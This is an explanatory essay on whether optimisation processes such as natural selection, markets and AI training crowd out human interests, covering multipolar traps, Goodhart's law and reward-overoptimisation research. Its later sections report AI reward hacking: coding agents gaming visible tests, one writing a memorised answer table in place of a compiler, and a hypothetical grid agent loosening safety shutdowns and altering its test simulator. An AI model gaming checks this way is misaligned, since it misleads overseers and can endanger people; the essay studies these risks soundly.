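# Could unchecked optimisation crowd out human interests as technology advances?

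## What is an optimisation process, and why might it crowd people out?

An optimisation process is anything that reliably pushes the world towards outcomes that rank high on some measure, whether or not it has intentions. Examples include natural selection, competitive markets and the training of AI systems. For several decades, economists, philosophers and AI researchers have debated whether such processes, as technology strengthens them, will crowd out whatever people value that does not help raise the score. This could happen without anyone wanting it. They also disagree about what has prevented it so far.

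### Selection, markets and training

In natural selection the measure is the number of surviving copies a variant leaves. Suppose one animal in a thousand carries a variant that gives it 5 per cent more surviving offspring than the others. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation, and carriers make up half the population after about 142 generations, without any animal planning it. If the variant also makes its carriers more anxious, it spreads at the same rate as long as they still have 5 per cent more surviving offspring, because anxiety affects the spread only through its effect on offspring.

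A competitive market works on firms in a similar way, with profit as the measure. A bakery whose costs exceed its income eventually closes, while one with a cheaper method expands and its rivals copy the method. The baker wants a living and the customer wants bread, but nobody decides how many bakeries the city should have or how early bakers should get up, because competition determines both.

With AI, the measure is an explicit score that engineers write down, such as how well the system predicts the next word of a text or how highly human raters judge its answers. A program runs the system on examples, works out how a small change to each of the system's internal numbers would alter the score, adjusts them all slightly to improve it, and repeats this many times. The engineers do not individually choose the habits that the system acquires as its score improves. The finished system may itself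 be an optimisation process, like a chess program that steers a game towards positions it rates as winning.

A definition this broad could count a river as optimising for reaching the sea. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, offers a test. It is useful to describe a system as having a target when an observer can predict a narrow end result but not the steps leading to it, especially after somebody has interfered with the system. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as much as supposing that the coin aims at heads. Markets often pass, since if a trade route closes, few people could say which detour the traders will find, but the goods will probably still arrive.

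### Optimisation power in bits

Optimisation power is how small and high-ranking a set of outcomes a process can reliably reach. To put a number on it, Yudkowsky starts with all the possible outcomes and ranks them by the measure in question. He then counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process achieved, and divides by the total. Call the resulting fraction p. The power of the process, in bits, is

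log₂(1/p)

A process that reliably reaches the best 1 in 1,024 outcomes has 10 bits of optimisation power, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes the process ends up in, so a process with 20 bits reliably reaches the best one in about a million.

Reliability matters because a random draw also sometimes lands in the best 1 in 1,024, so a single hit might be luck. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* therefore proposed averaging the score over the results a process could be expected to produce, and using the score for a single result only to describe that result.

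The bits measure the size of the target but not how hard it is to hit. Another commenter pointed out that only two strings of ten million ones and zeros have no matching neighbours, so either one scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can produce it. A pleasant-sounding music file of the same length scores lower and is far harder to make. Yudkowsky accepts that the measure does not track what people find impressive, and says it was never meant to. That makes it suitable for the present subject, since natural selection produced eyes and wings without any foresight.

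A more awkward problem is that the score depends on the starting point. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of proposed measures, makes explicit that the calculation needs a default, meaning some belief about which outcomes would occur if the process did nothing. Imagine a firm whose profits only 1 in 1,024 randomly generated business plans would match, but which 1 in 4 existing firms do match. It scores 10 bits against the first default and 2 against the second. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems, and a participant in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* judged his measure to be of little practical use. That seems fair for ranking real institutions, but the measure is good for showing why greater power might be a danger.

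Suppose there are 1,048,576 possible outcomes, one in a thousand of them is good for people, and whether an outcome is good for people is unrelated to how profitable it is. A process with 1 bit of power confines the world to the more profitable half. About 524 good outcomes remain, and people can still steer towards one of them by other means, such as law or custom. A process with 20 bits leaves a single outcome, which has a one in a thousand chance of being good, and people can no longer steer towards a different one. Real targets are rarely unrelated to what people want, so the example is too pessimistic for some cases and too optimistic for those in which the two conflict. But it shows how a weak process can be harmless while a strong one with the same target is not.

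### Proxies, alignment and human interests

Most targets in human affairs are proxies, or measurable stand-ins for what people care about. Profit stands in for useful goods, votes for good government, and clicks for interesting articles. People use proxies because they can't measure what they care about directly, and a proxy usually tracks it to some degree.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what people want, so it depends on which people are meant. An AI sales assistant that talks customers into needless purchases may be well aligned with the shop but badly aligned with the customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to economies, cultures and states, based on how far each satisfies what humans want.

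"Human interests" covers people's welfare, the things they value for their own sake, and their say over their future. These usually occur together, but not always. The subjects of a kindly dictator who keeps them well fed have no say over their future, and monks in a poor monastery may have little material comfort but much of what they value.

### The argument, step by step

With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

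1. Natural selection, markets, AI training and similar processes aim at targets that match human interests only in part.
2. Competition removes those who hold back. A firm, state or lineage that gives up some of the target to protect something else loses ground to rivals that do not.
3. Certain brakes have so far limited the damage.
4. Technology weakens those brakes.
5. Human interests that do not serve the target are therefore eventually crowded out.

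In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander (2014) lists four things that can restrain optimisation: spare resources, physical limits, links between the target and what people want, and coordination. He also popularised the term "multipolar trap" for the situation in the second step. In this kind of competition, each party gains by sacrificing a shared value, so all end up worse off and none can stop alone.

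The first step is hard to deny, since a smelter can make a profit while polluting the air its neighbours breathe. The second is a matter of degree. Holding back is fatal to a firm where competition is fierce, but a firm with a patent or loyal customers can be generous for decades. The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which is less secure than the numbered form suggests, because technology can also strengthen a brake. Alexander grants that the internet helps people to find one another and organise, though he doubts that this will be enough. The conclusion follows only if the old brakes fail faster than people can build new ones. The argument is also difficult to refute with present evidence, because "eventually" gives no date.

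The obvious objection is that the past looks nothing like this. Life produced minds and then civilisation, and ordinary people have become much richer over the last two centuries. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) calls the belief that this record will continue the "Panglossian view" and gives two answers to it. One is that the record may be partly luck. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, everyone able to wonder about it would still be living on one of the exceptions. This is a good point about the survival of life, but it does little to explain away the rise in living standards since 1800, because a world that had stayed poor would also have had people in it to wonder.

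Bostrom's other answer is that incomes rose because the economy grew faster than the population, and the population grew slowly for reasons that might not last. Children take many years to mature, and most people have no great wish to leave as many descendants as possible. If they did, he observes, they would be queuing to donate to sperm and egg banks. Human desires evolved under older conditions, and selection has not had time to adapt them to the new ones. Bostrom claims only that the evidence supports agnosticism, rather than confidence, about whether the bad outcome will happen.

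### From Malthus to gradual disempowerment

The oldest version of the argument comes from the English clergyman and economist Thomas Malthus, who wrote in 1798 that an unchecked population grows faster than its food supply, so the extra people soon use up any gain in prosperity.

Two centuries of growth seemed to have put this concern to rest, but the economist Robin Hanson revived it in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) for minds that run on computers. He imagined "uploads", working software models of particular human brains, and asked what would happen once such a person could be copied as easily as a file. In his example, a contract lawyer agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. Even a few such lawyers would keep copying themselves until the wage for contract law fell close to the lowest that any of them would accept, and other contract lawyers would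 lose their jobs. Fast copying also brings back the selection of values, because those who most want copies of themselves, and can pay for them, soon make up most of the population. Hanson was fairly cheerful about this. He expected total wealth to rise, and advised people to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, rather than delay them.

Four years later, Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) applied the same reasoning to the settlement of space. If settlers differ in their values and nobody can enforce ownership of places no one has reached yet, the front of the expansion will eventually consist of those who travel at the highest speed they can sustain, whatever the first settlers hoped for. Growth and losses there are both enormous. On average, only one of the ships that leave each settlement at the leading edge survives to found another.

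In 2004, Bostrom raised a further question, whether the winners of such a contest would have any value. In one of his scenarios, uploads hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking, then their decision-making, because uploads that do these tasks themselves are less efficient and lose out. Eventually, there may be no conscious mind left in the system. In another scenario, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except drudgery.

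Hanson (2009), in *This is the Dream Time*, calculated that if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, while our galaxy contains only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Growth on that scale has to stop. But groups that have many children can keep doing so unless a strong central authority prevents it, so he expected most distant descendants to live near subsistence and to regard the present as a brief, rich and rather deluded exception. In *Dreamtime Drift*, Hanson (2024) thought he had paid too little attention to how culture changes within this exceptional period. He now worries that selection on cultures has become too weak, which is nearly the reverse of the usual worry. He thinks cultures are drifting into habits that do not sustain them, and that the return to adaptive behaviour could be painful.

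In 2014, Alexander connected the argument to existing problems by treating sweatshops, arms races and corporate subsidies as instances of the same pattern as the futurists' scenarios. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues recast it around AI that replaces people at work and in government. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, as distinct from a takeover, in which AI systems deliberately seize power. Their version doesn't require a population explosion or uploads. It does assume that AI will keep improving without interruption, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes of gradual scenarios in general. The fourth step of the argument relies on much the same assumption.

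### Poorer, without a say, or gone

These writers do not all fear the same thing. "Crowding out" can mean that people become poorer, that they lose influence, or that what they value disappears, and evidence for one of these may not be evidence for another.

In Hanson's world of copied workers, people end up poor. If total wealth grows tenfold while the population grows a hundredfold, the economy looks very successful, but the average person has a tenth of what people had before. Hanson still expects the descendants he describes to be "basically happy" living near subsistence. People can have friendship and music on low wages, as they have for most of history.

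People could also lose their say while remaining comfortable. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, wages fall towards zero as a share of the economy, but people live well on investments or state payments. They have less and less influence over what the economy produces, until almost all output serves the operations of AI systems. The change would not show up in national income, which might well be soaring.

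The disappearance of what people value is a separate problem, and Bostrom's society of mindless modules is the extreme case. This society, which he calls "uninhabited", has abundant wealth and technology but nobody who could benefit from them. Bostrom is troubled that its machines feel nothing. He doesn't mind that they have replaced biological humans, since he thinks conscious machines could matter just as much as people do.

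Reasonable people will disagree about an intermediate case, in which beings who enjoy their lives remain as numerous as before but own a steadily shrinking share of everything. Bostrom counts this as a disaster because of the good that could have been done with the rest. Kulveit and colleagues say much the same of relative disempowerment, even if nobody's living standard falls below today's. Someone who cares mainly about how actual people fare could find little wrong with this future, provided it lasted.

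Whether it would last depends partly on economics. Kulveit and colleagues describe how a loss of influence could lead to poverty if AI-run businesses bid for the land, energy and raw materials that people need, raising prices until people can't afford even necessities. They call this absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment would not automatically lead to it, because people could still buy what they need if their incomes rose as fast as prices. But by then their income would come from property or the state, and they would have little power left to defend either source.

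## How can competition make everyone give up something they value?

Alexander illustrates the multipolar trap with a lake full of fish farms. The example comes from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a repost of his earlier critique of strict free-market politics.

### A thousand fish farms

A thousand identical farms share the lake. In clean water each would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste lowers the monthly earnings of every farm, its own included, by $1. With all thousand polluting, each farm loses $1,000 and earns nothing. Then someone invents a filter that removes a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. All the farms install it, and each earns $700.

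One farmer, Steve, gets tired of paying for his filter and switches it off. He now earns $999 a month, because the only waste in the lake is his own, while everyone else earns $699. His neighbours see this and start doing the same. If n farms run without filters, a farm without one earns 1,000 − n dollars and a farm with one earns 700 − n.

| Farms without a filter | Profit with a filter | Profit without a filter | Total for the lake |
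|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 | $490,000 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

Alexander's figures are right, except that the gain from switching off a filter is $299, not $300, because a farm's own waste also costs it $1. The gain is the same no matter how many other farms filter, so a farmer who cares only about profit will switch his filter off regardless of what he expects the others to do. The other 999 farms each lose $1, so the farms as a group are $700 poorer.

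Steve earns more than his original $700 until 300 farms have switched off their filters. After that he is worse off than when everyone filtered, but switching his own filter back on would cost him another $299 a month. Once more than 700 farms have switched off their filters, those that still filter lose money. A farmer who kept filtering on principle would eventually go bankrupt, unless he had savings or some other income.

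Steve proposes a pact to use filters. Everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999 while the signatories earn $699, and soon they are switching off their filters again. Dividing the lake into private plots wouldn't help, because waste drifts across the boundaries. In Alexander's answer, Steve declares himself "King of the Lake" and threatens force against anyone who doesn't filter.

The king wouldn't need power over every farm on the lake. If 301 farms could bind themselves to filter while the other 699 did not, each farm that filtered would earn $1 a month instead of nothing. But each farm that didn't filter would earn $301, so every farm would rather let others do the filtering.

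The best-known real case in *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* is the northern cod fishery off Canada. Crews worried about warnings of a collapse, but they kept fishing because competitors would catch any fish they spared, and the fishery collapsed.

Alexander generalises from the fish farms and thirteen other cases. Once every competitor has sacrificed something to get ahead, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but they have all lost what they sacrificed. He expects competitors to keep making such sacrifices until they have nothing left to give up.

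Readers discussing Armstrong's *Moloch* (2014), a reply to Alexander, pointed out that economists already had names for parts of this. Robert Frank's "positional arms race" describes rivals whose efforts cancel out, as when two hostile countries both buy more bombs. The fish farms involve an "externality", a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

### Selection without anyone choosing

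The fish farmers at least make a decision. A value can also lose ground when nobody changes their behaviour at all.

Suppose there are two types of settler. One puts everything into expansion and grows by 10 per cent per cycle. The other grows by 9 per cent, because it spends the rest on things it values, such as music and long holidays. The faster type starts as 1 per cent of the total, so the slower type outnumbers it 99 to 1. Each cycle multiplies the ratio of fast to slow by 1.10/1.09, or about 1.009. The two types draw level after

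ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.09) ≈ 503 cycles

After another 503 cycles, the slower type is down to 1 per cent, though nobody has attacked anyone or given up music. A smaller indulgence only delays this. If the slower type grew by 9.9 per cent per cycle, the faster one would need about 5,050 cycles to catch up.

How long this takes depends on the length of a cycle. At one cycle per human generation of 25 years, 503 cycles take about 12,600 years, which is roughly how long people have farmed. At one a year they take about five centuries, and at one a week less than ten years. Faster copying therefore shortens the process greatly, provided the advantage per cycle stays the same. A bakery wouldn't grow by 10 per cent a week just because it did its accounts weekly, but minds or programs that people could copy like files might grow that fast.

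The slower settlers do not become poorer while there is room to expand. By the time the two types are equal in size, the slower one has grown more than a billion billion times. No real population could keep growing like that, and once the total stops growing, a falling share means an actual loss. On an island with 1,000 fields, the slower type would fall from 990 fields to 500 and then to 10.

In a similar case in the 1960s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman gave a virus's RNA, the molecule that carries its genes, everything it needed to be copied in a test tube. Shorter strands were copied faster and displaced the original. Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* uses this result to warn that when technology removes a constraint, the traits that helped people live with it become a burden, and people who shed them outcompete people who keep them. Sotala suggests that even personal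 identity may exist only because people cannot join their brains together. This is speculative, and the comparison is weakened by the fact that the RNA only had to be copied, while human traits often serve several purposes, so losing one would be a greater disadvantage.

The spread of farming is a real example. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes how early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers but could feed more people from the same land. The larger farming groups tended to win fights over territory, so hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although most people would probably not have chosen it. Farming eventually made far richer societies possible, but the hundreds of generations in between did not benefit.

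### What a trap needs

A multipolar trap requires rivalry, meaning that one party's gain harms the others or lets it replace them. A community that could defend its land with few resources could ignore faster-growing neighbours. Assadi therefore includes a strong advantage for defenders among the conditions that could free people from competitive pressure.

Giving up the value must also bring a competitive gain. Often this is true of only part of the value. Armstrong imagines a political party that does best with 80 per cent fluff and 20 per cent substance. Competition would push parties towards that mixture, but a party with no substance would lose.

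Traps also depend on the lack of an enforceable agreement. Suppose the fish farmers draw up a contract that takes effect only if all thousand sign, after which a court fines anyone who stops filtering. A farmer who refuses to sign then earns nothing instead of $700, and cheating doesn't pay if the fine is above $299. One farmer could still demand money to sign, so the court might have to decide whether he had any right to pollute.

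The remaining condition is that competitors have little slack. A fish farmer with large savings can run a filter at a loss for years. But slack helps competitors survive more than it helps them keep their influence. Both types of settler have plenty to spare while they expand, yet the slower type still becomes a smaller share of the total.

### How perfect is real competition?

Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) that the world mostly doesn't look like this. (Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, is Alexander's name for the forces behind the traps.) Kingdoms don't always expand until they collapse, employers often pay more than the minimum wage, most military budgets take a tolerable share of the economy, and coffee isn't regularly found to contain poison. Mowshowitz thinks people despair because they assume competitors must make any sacrifice that would make them stronger,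 which is roughly true only under perfect competition.

His follow-up, *Perfect Competition*, explains how much that requires. A perfectly competitive market has many buyers and sellers, identical products, full information, free entry and exit, and no transport costs. Together these conditions force the price down to the cost of production, so sellers have nothing left to spend on anything else. If any condition fails, sellers may keep a margin. When Mowshowitz searched the web for a real example, the top result was farmers' markets, which he had already picked as an example of highly imperfect competition.

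Some markets are harsher than textbook perfect competition. Firms invest heavily in ride-hailing, for instance, hoping to dominate it later. When too many do this and cannot easily leave, they all lose money. Mowshowitz calls this "super-perfect competition".

This is a strong reply to the claim that competition destroys everything except the thing people compete for, but a weaker reply to the fish farm example, which does not depend on perfect competition. The same problem would arise with only two farms if each farm's waste cost each of them $200 a month. A filter costing $300 a month would save them $400 between them but save its owner only $200, so neither would buy one. Imperfect competition limits how much people lose in such traps but does not prevent them.

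The list of failed predictions has a similar limitation. Coffee is safe partly because governments punish people who poison it, so the example shows that people can prevent a trap, but it gives little evidence of what would happen if they stopped trying. Mowshowitz does describe one limit on competition that requires no agreement. If competition becomes so harsh that nobody can raise children or maintain infrastructure, society becomes fragile and the next shock makes it collapse. This limits how long the misery can last, although the collapse would also cause suffering.

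### Does ordinary decency break the trap?

Real people are rarely as selfish as the fish farmers, who care only about their own profits. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two-person version of the lake, each player does better by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats. Many people cooperate anyway, including prison inmates in one experiment. People have even more reason to cooperate when they expect to meet again.

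Trust can also undermine a bad system from within. Alexander imagines a country whose citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who disobeys or objects. Everyone hates the rule, but nobody dares to break it first. In a real country, somebody might admit over dinner that the rule was absurd. Their family probably wouldn't kill them, and the idea could spread from one trusted friend to another until the rule collapsed. Just a few informers would make such conversations dangerous, so trust works better against a foolish custom than against a police state.

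Mild concern for others would not be enough by itself to save the lake. A farmer who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the other farms $999 in total, so he will keep filtering if he values a dollar of their profit at more than about 30 cents of his own. If he values it at 5 cents, sparing them that loss is worth only about $50 to him, and he switches off. Mild concern may still persuade people to sign a contract and report those who break it.

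Even people who care strongly about others may not make a sacrifice if it would make no difference on its own. In another example from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, a firm has a million customers who each pay it $100 a year, and it makes an extra $10 million by doing something that appals them all. Its rival charges $150. A boycott would make the firm stop only if more than 100,000 people joined. Anyone who expects fewer to join would pay an extra $50 for nothing, and anyone who expects more than enough to join can keep paying $100 and leave the boycott to them. The filter is an easier case because each filter spares the other farms $999 whether or not anyone else has one.

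Selection also works against kind farmers. A farmer who filters out of kindness earns $300 a month less than a neighbour who does not. If farms use their profits to expand, the less considerate farmers will own a growing share of the lake, even if every kind farmer stays kind. Kindness does not change which farms grow fastest unless it also leads people to reward cooperation or punish cheating.

### Would technology change the answer?

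Both objections describe the world today, and defenders of the argument reply that technology may change it. Mowshowitz largely agrees, and says his reassurance would not hold against artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work, or any other extremely strong optimiser. He also grants in *Perfect Competition* that a technologically advanced society in which little changed could be far more dangerous, because the shocks that now break up bad systems might stop.

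Assadi gives two reasons why competition may seem weaker today than it is in the long run. One is Hanson's point that incomes far above subsistence may not last. The other is that technology is changing so fast that selection has little time to spread whatever works best before something else works better. If progress slowed, a successful practice might have time to take over. This is awkward for those who fear technology itself, because it implies that rapid progress protects against selection and that the danger is stagnation.

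Technology could also help people escape this kind of competition. Assadi suggests that reliable lie detection might make promises easier to trust, and that AGI systems with stable goals could enforce rules indefinitely. The critics are therefore right that competition need not eliminate everything people value. Their evidence from the present is good, but it is much weaker evidence about a world of cheap copies, where kindness and spare income might no longer offer the same protection.

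Assadi argues that anyone very confident of avoiding a future determined by competition should also be very confident that there will be at least one of a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage for defenders. This assumes that nothing else could prevent such a future. Constant technological change might prevent it, if it kept any one way of competing from staying ahead for the 500 or so cycles it needs. But when copying takes a week, 500 cycles take only about a decade.

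## What happens to whatever the goal leaves out?

A goal can crowd out human interests even without competition. In the Greek story, King Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold. He has no rivals and gets exactly what he asked for, but he starves because he forgot to make an exception for food.

The story illustrates Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975, and other scholars gave it this general form in the 1990s. As a saying, it leaves open how much harm follows and whether some measures are exempt.

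### Wheat and woodland

Suppose an automated system manages a valley of 100 hectares. Wheat grows on p hectares, woodland covers q, and the rest lies bare. The villagers value both, and the value of the valley to them is

ln p + ln q

where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling either area adds about 0.7 and halving it subtracts the same amount, so each hectare of woodland matters more as the woodland shrinks. The system's goal is to grow as much wheat as possible, and woodland plays no part in it. Bare land is the easiest to plough, so the system starts there.

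| Wheat (p) | Woodland (q) | Bare | Value to the villagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 30 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 7.4 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.3 |

At first, pursuing the goal benefits the villagers. Ploughing the bare land raises the value from 6.9 to 7.8, the most the valley can provide. After that, every new hectare of wheat replaces a hectare of woodland. The villagers are still better off than at the start until wheat covers about 89 hectares, so for most of this time they have reason to be pleased with the system. The worst losses come at the end. Going from 99 hectares of wheat to 99.9 increases the harvest by less than 1 per cent and destroys nine-tenths of the remaining woodland.

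Now suppose a law protects 20 hectares of woodland. The system stops at 80 hectares of wheat and the value stays at 7.4, however powerful the system is. But if the law protected fewer than about 11 hectares, the villagers would end up worse off than they began.

### A theorem about incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses some of them. The optimiser maximises a fixed goal that covers only some of the attributes.

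If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the goal omits ends at its lowest possible level. That may be tolerable, as with the protected woodland. But people end up below any given level of welfare, however low, if two conditions hold. The first is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The second is that, for every level of welfare, the possible states at or above it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns, which the valley has, tend to produce this second condition. The result holds whatever method the optimiser uses and whichever attributes the goal omits.

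Several of these assumptions can fail in practice. Laws and physical limits often keep the things people value from falling below a certain level. An optimiser may also need something that its goal omits. If the wheat depended on bees living in the woodland, the system would keep some trees to protect the harvest.

A goal may also include everything people value but get the proportions wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection by Neth that the theorem does not cover such goals. Giving something too little weight has a very different effect from leaving it out. If the valley's system gave woodland half as much weight as wheat, it would settle at about 67 hectares of wheat and 33 of woodland, with a value of 7.7. With a tenth of the weight, it would settle at 91 and 9, with a value of 6.7. That is slightly worse than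 at the start, but no amount of extra power would lower it further.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) analyse AI agents whose behaviour depends partly on a score and partly on what their designers want. They prove that, in their model, such an agent always puts too little effort into whatever the score does not measure, though this neglect is not necessarily ruinous. The proof applies a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that people paid for measurable tasks neglect the others.

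A goal that nearly matches human values gives less protection if it is badly wrong about a single outcome. Cross and colleagues imagine an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach. People value three of the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. The agent's goal matches these values except that it puts the crash at 1. An agent choosing at random would cause a crash a quarter of the time, while a perfect optimiser of this goal would cause one every time. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state of the world as perfect, a test that tolerates even one wrongly valued state can let through a catastrophic goal. The proof does not show that training is likely to produce such a goal, which would be a much stronger result.

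The easiest assumption for people to change is that the goal stays fixed. In the valley, an extra hectare of wheat is worth about 1/p and an extra hectare of woodland about 1/q. At the start these values are 0.05 and 0.02, so it makes sense to reward wheat. They become equal at 50 hectares each, and the villagers should then change the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated corrections like this can guarantee improvement if the optimiser doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. People must also remain able to change the goal or switch the optimiser off. A faster system therefore needs either faster supervision or a firmer minimum for whatever the goal leaves out.

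### Measuring the rise and fall

AI developers often train a "reward model" to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimise a language model to score highly on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this setup to measure Goodhart's law in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimised answers to score highly on these proxies, and used the large model to check whether the answers were improving.

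They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so choosing the best of 1,024 applies 10 bits of optimisation power. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the language model itself towards higher scores. In both cases the true reward R first rose and then fell, and these formulas fitted it well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

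Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far optimisation has moved the model's answers from where they started. The number α reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and β how quickly it begins to mislead. In the best-of-n formula, true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they tested it on up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so people could optimise further against them before quality fell.

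These experiments used GPT-3 models, which are several generations old, but later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits training methods that use no separate reward model. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that with best-of-n sampling and some related methods, true reward can change direction at most once. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found is therefore one of four possibilities, and where it occurs, developers who can locate the peak can stop there.

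Developers can also retrain the proxy on fresh judgements as they go. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), retraining reduced the problem with each round but never removed it entirely, and the gains levelled off after about three rounds.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled in something the 2022 formulas had left unclear, namely how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K the permitted KL divergence, which is d². The best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

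√min(ln M, K)

More optimisation helps until K reaches about ln M, and beyond that point it risks doing harm. But ln M grows very slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from a thousand to a million only doubles ln M, and because the achievable gain grows with the square root of ln M, it rises by about 41 per cent. Aouad and colleagues tested this formula with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter judge model, and it fitted well. A formula using ln M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the square root. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model as the judge, so their results leave out the mistakes people make about what they want.

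*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic test, setting AI coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an entire operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not a second set that used the features together. They passed nearly all the visible tests and did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap in scores needed to rank among the worst tenth of cases rose by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in program size. One agent produced a 2,900-line table of memorised answers instead of a compiler.

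Stronger models had smaller gaps, but longer searches for a solution did not reliably close them. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which seems too strong, because an agent may fail the hidden tests through lack of skill. A gap also shows only that the visible score overstates quality, and quality may still be rising. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) offers better evidence that optimisation itself encourages cheating. It compared two closely related DeepSeek models on the same tasks, and the one with more reinforcement learning exploited loopholes substantially more often.

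### Proxies that stay harmless

Some inaccurate proxies do no damage. If a judge scores every answer ten points too high, the best answer still comes first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a constant error like this to show that inaccuracy alone does not make true quality fall. Errors can even help. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), training can stall for a long time on mediocre answers, so a proxy that undervalues those answers may lead to better results than an accurate one.

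*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign form, and treats the proxy score as the true goal plus an error. Suppose the goal and the error are unrelated and follow bell curves, with variances of 4 and 1 respectively. The goal then rises by about 0.8 points for every point that selection adds to the score, without limit. Among the very highest scorers, the score eventually stops indicating which is better, but all of them are very good.

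The result changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but far more common than a bell curve would predict. The highest scores then come mostly from enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that in this case a system can reach extremely high scores while its true value stays about where it was before optimisation, even with a penalty for straying from its original behaviour. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors also tend to occur where the true value is low, and optimisation drives the true value to its minimum.

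This is a good reason to doubt that every imperfect proxy must end in disaster. But the benign case assumes that the score can rise without harming the goal. That assumption fails in the valley, where the largest harvests are possible only with almost no woodland. It is also hard to know in advance which case applies, because the errors that matter most are in extreme outcomes that nobody has yet observed.

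### When more power turns help into harm

Extra optimisation power becomes harmful when the goal omits or misrepresents something people value and further progress towards the goal reduces it. The optimiser must also be strong enough to reach outcomes where the two conflict before a required minimum of the valued thing, or a change of goal, stops it.

A more capable optimiser can do more harm to whatever its goal leaves out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and earns rewards for fewer outages and for passing safety simulations. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted, but a very capable one could reduce the number of outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still passed. This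 could lead to a catastrophic blackout.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes causes a catastrophe unless people give it an impractical amount of information about their preferences. A suitably limited agent can still do better than no agent, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". They assume that most outcomes are nearly worthless, and that knowing the value of one kind of outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. The second assumption is pessimistic, since someone who knows that people dislike floods can guess that they dislike fires. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking have been benign.

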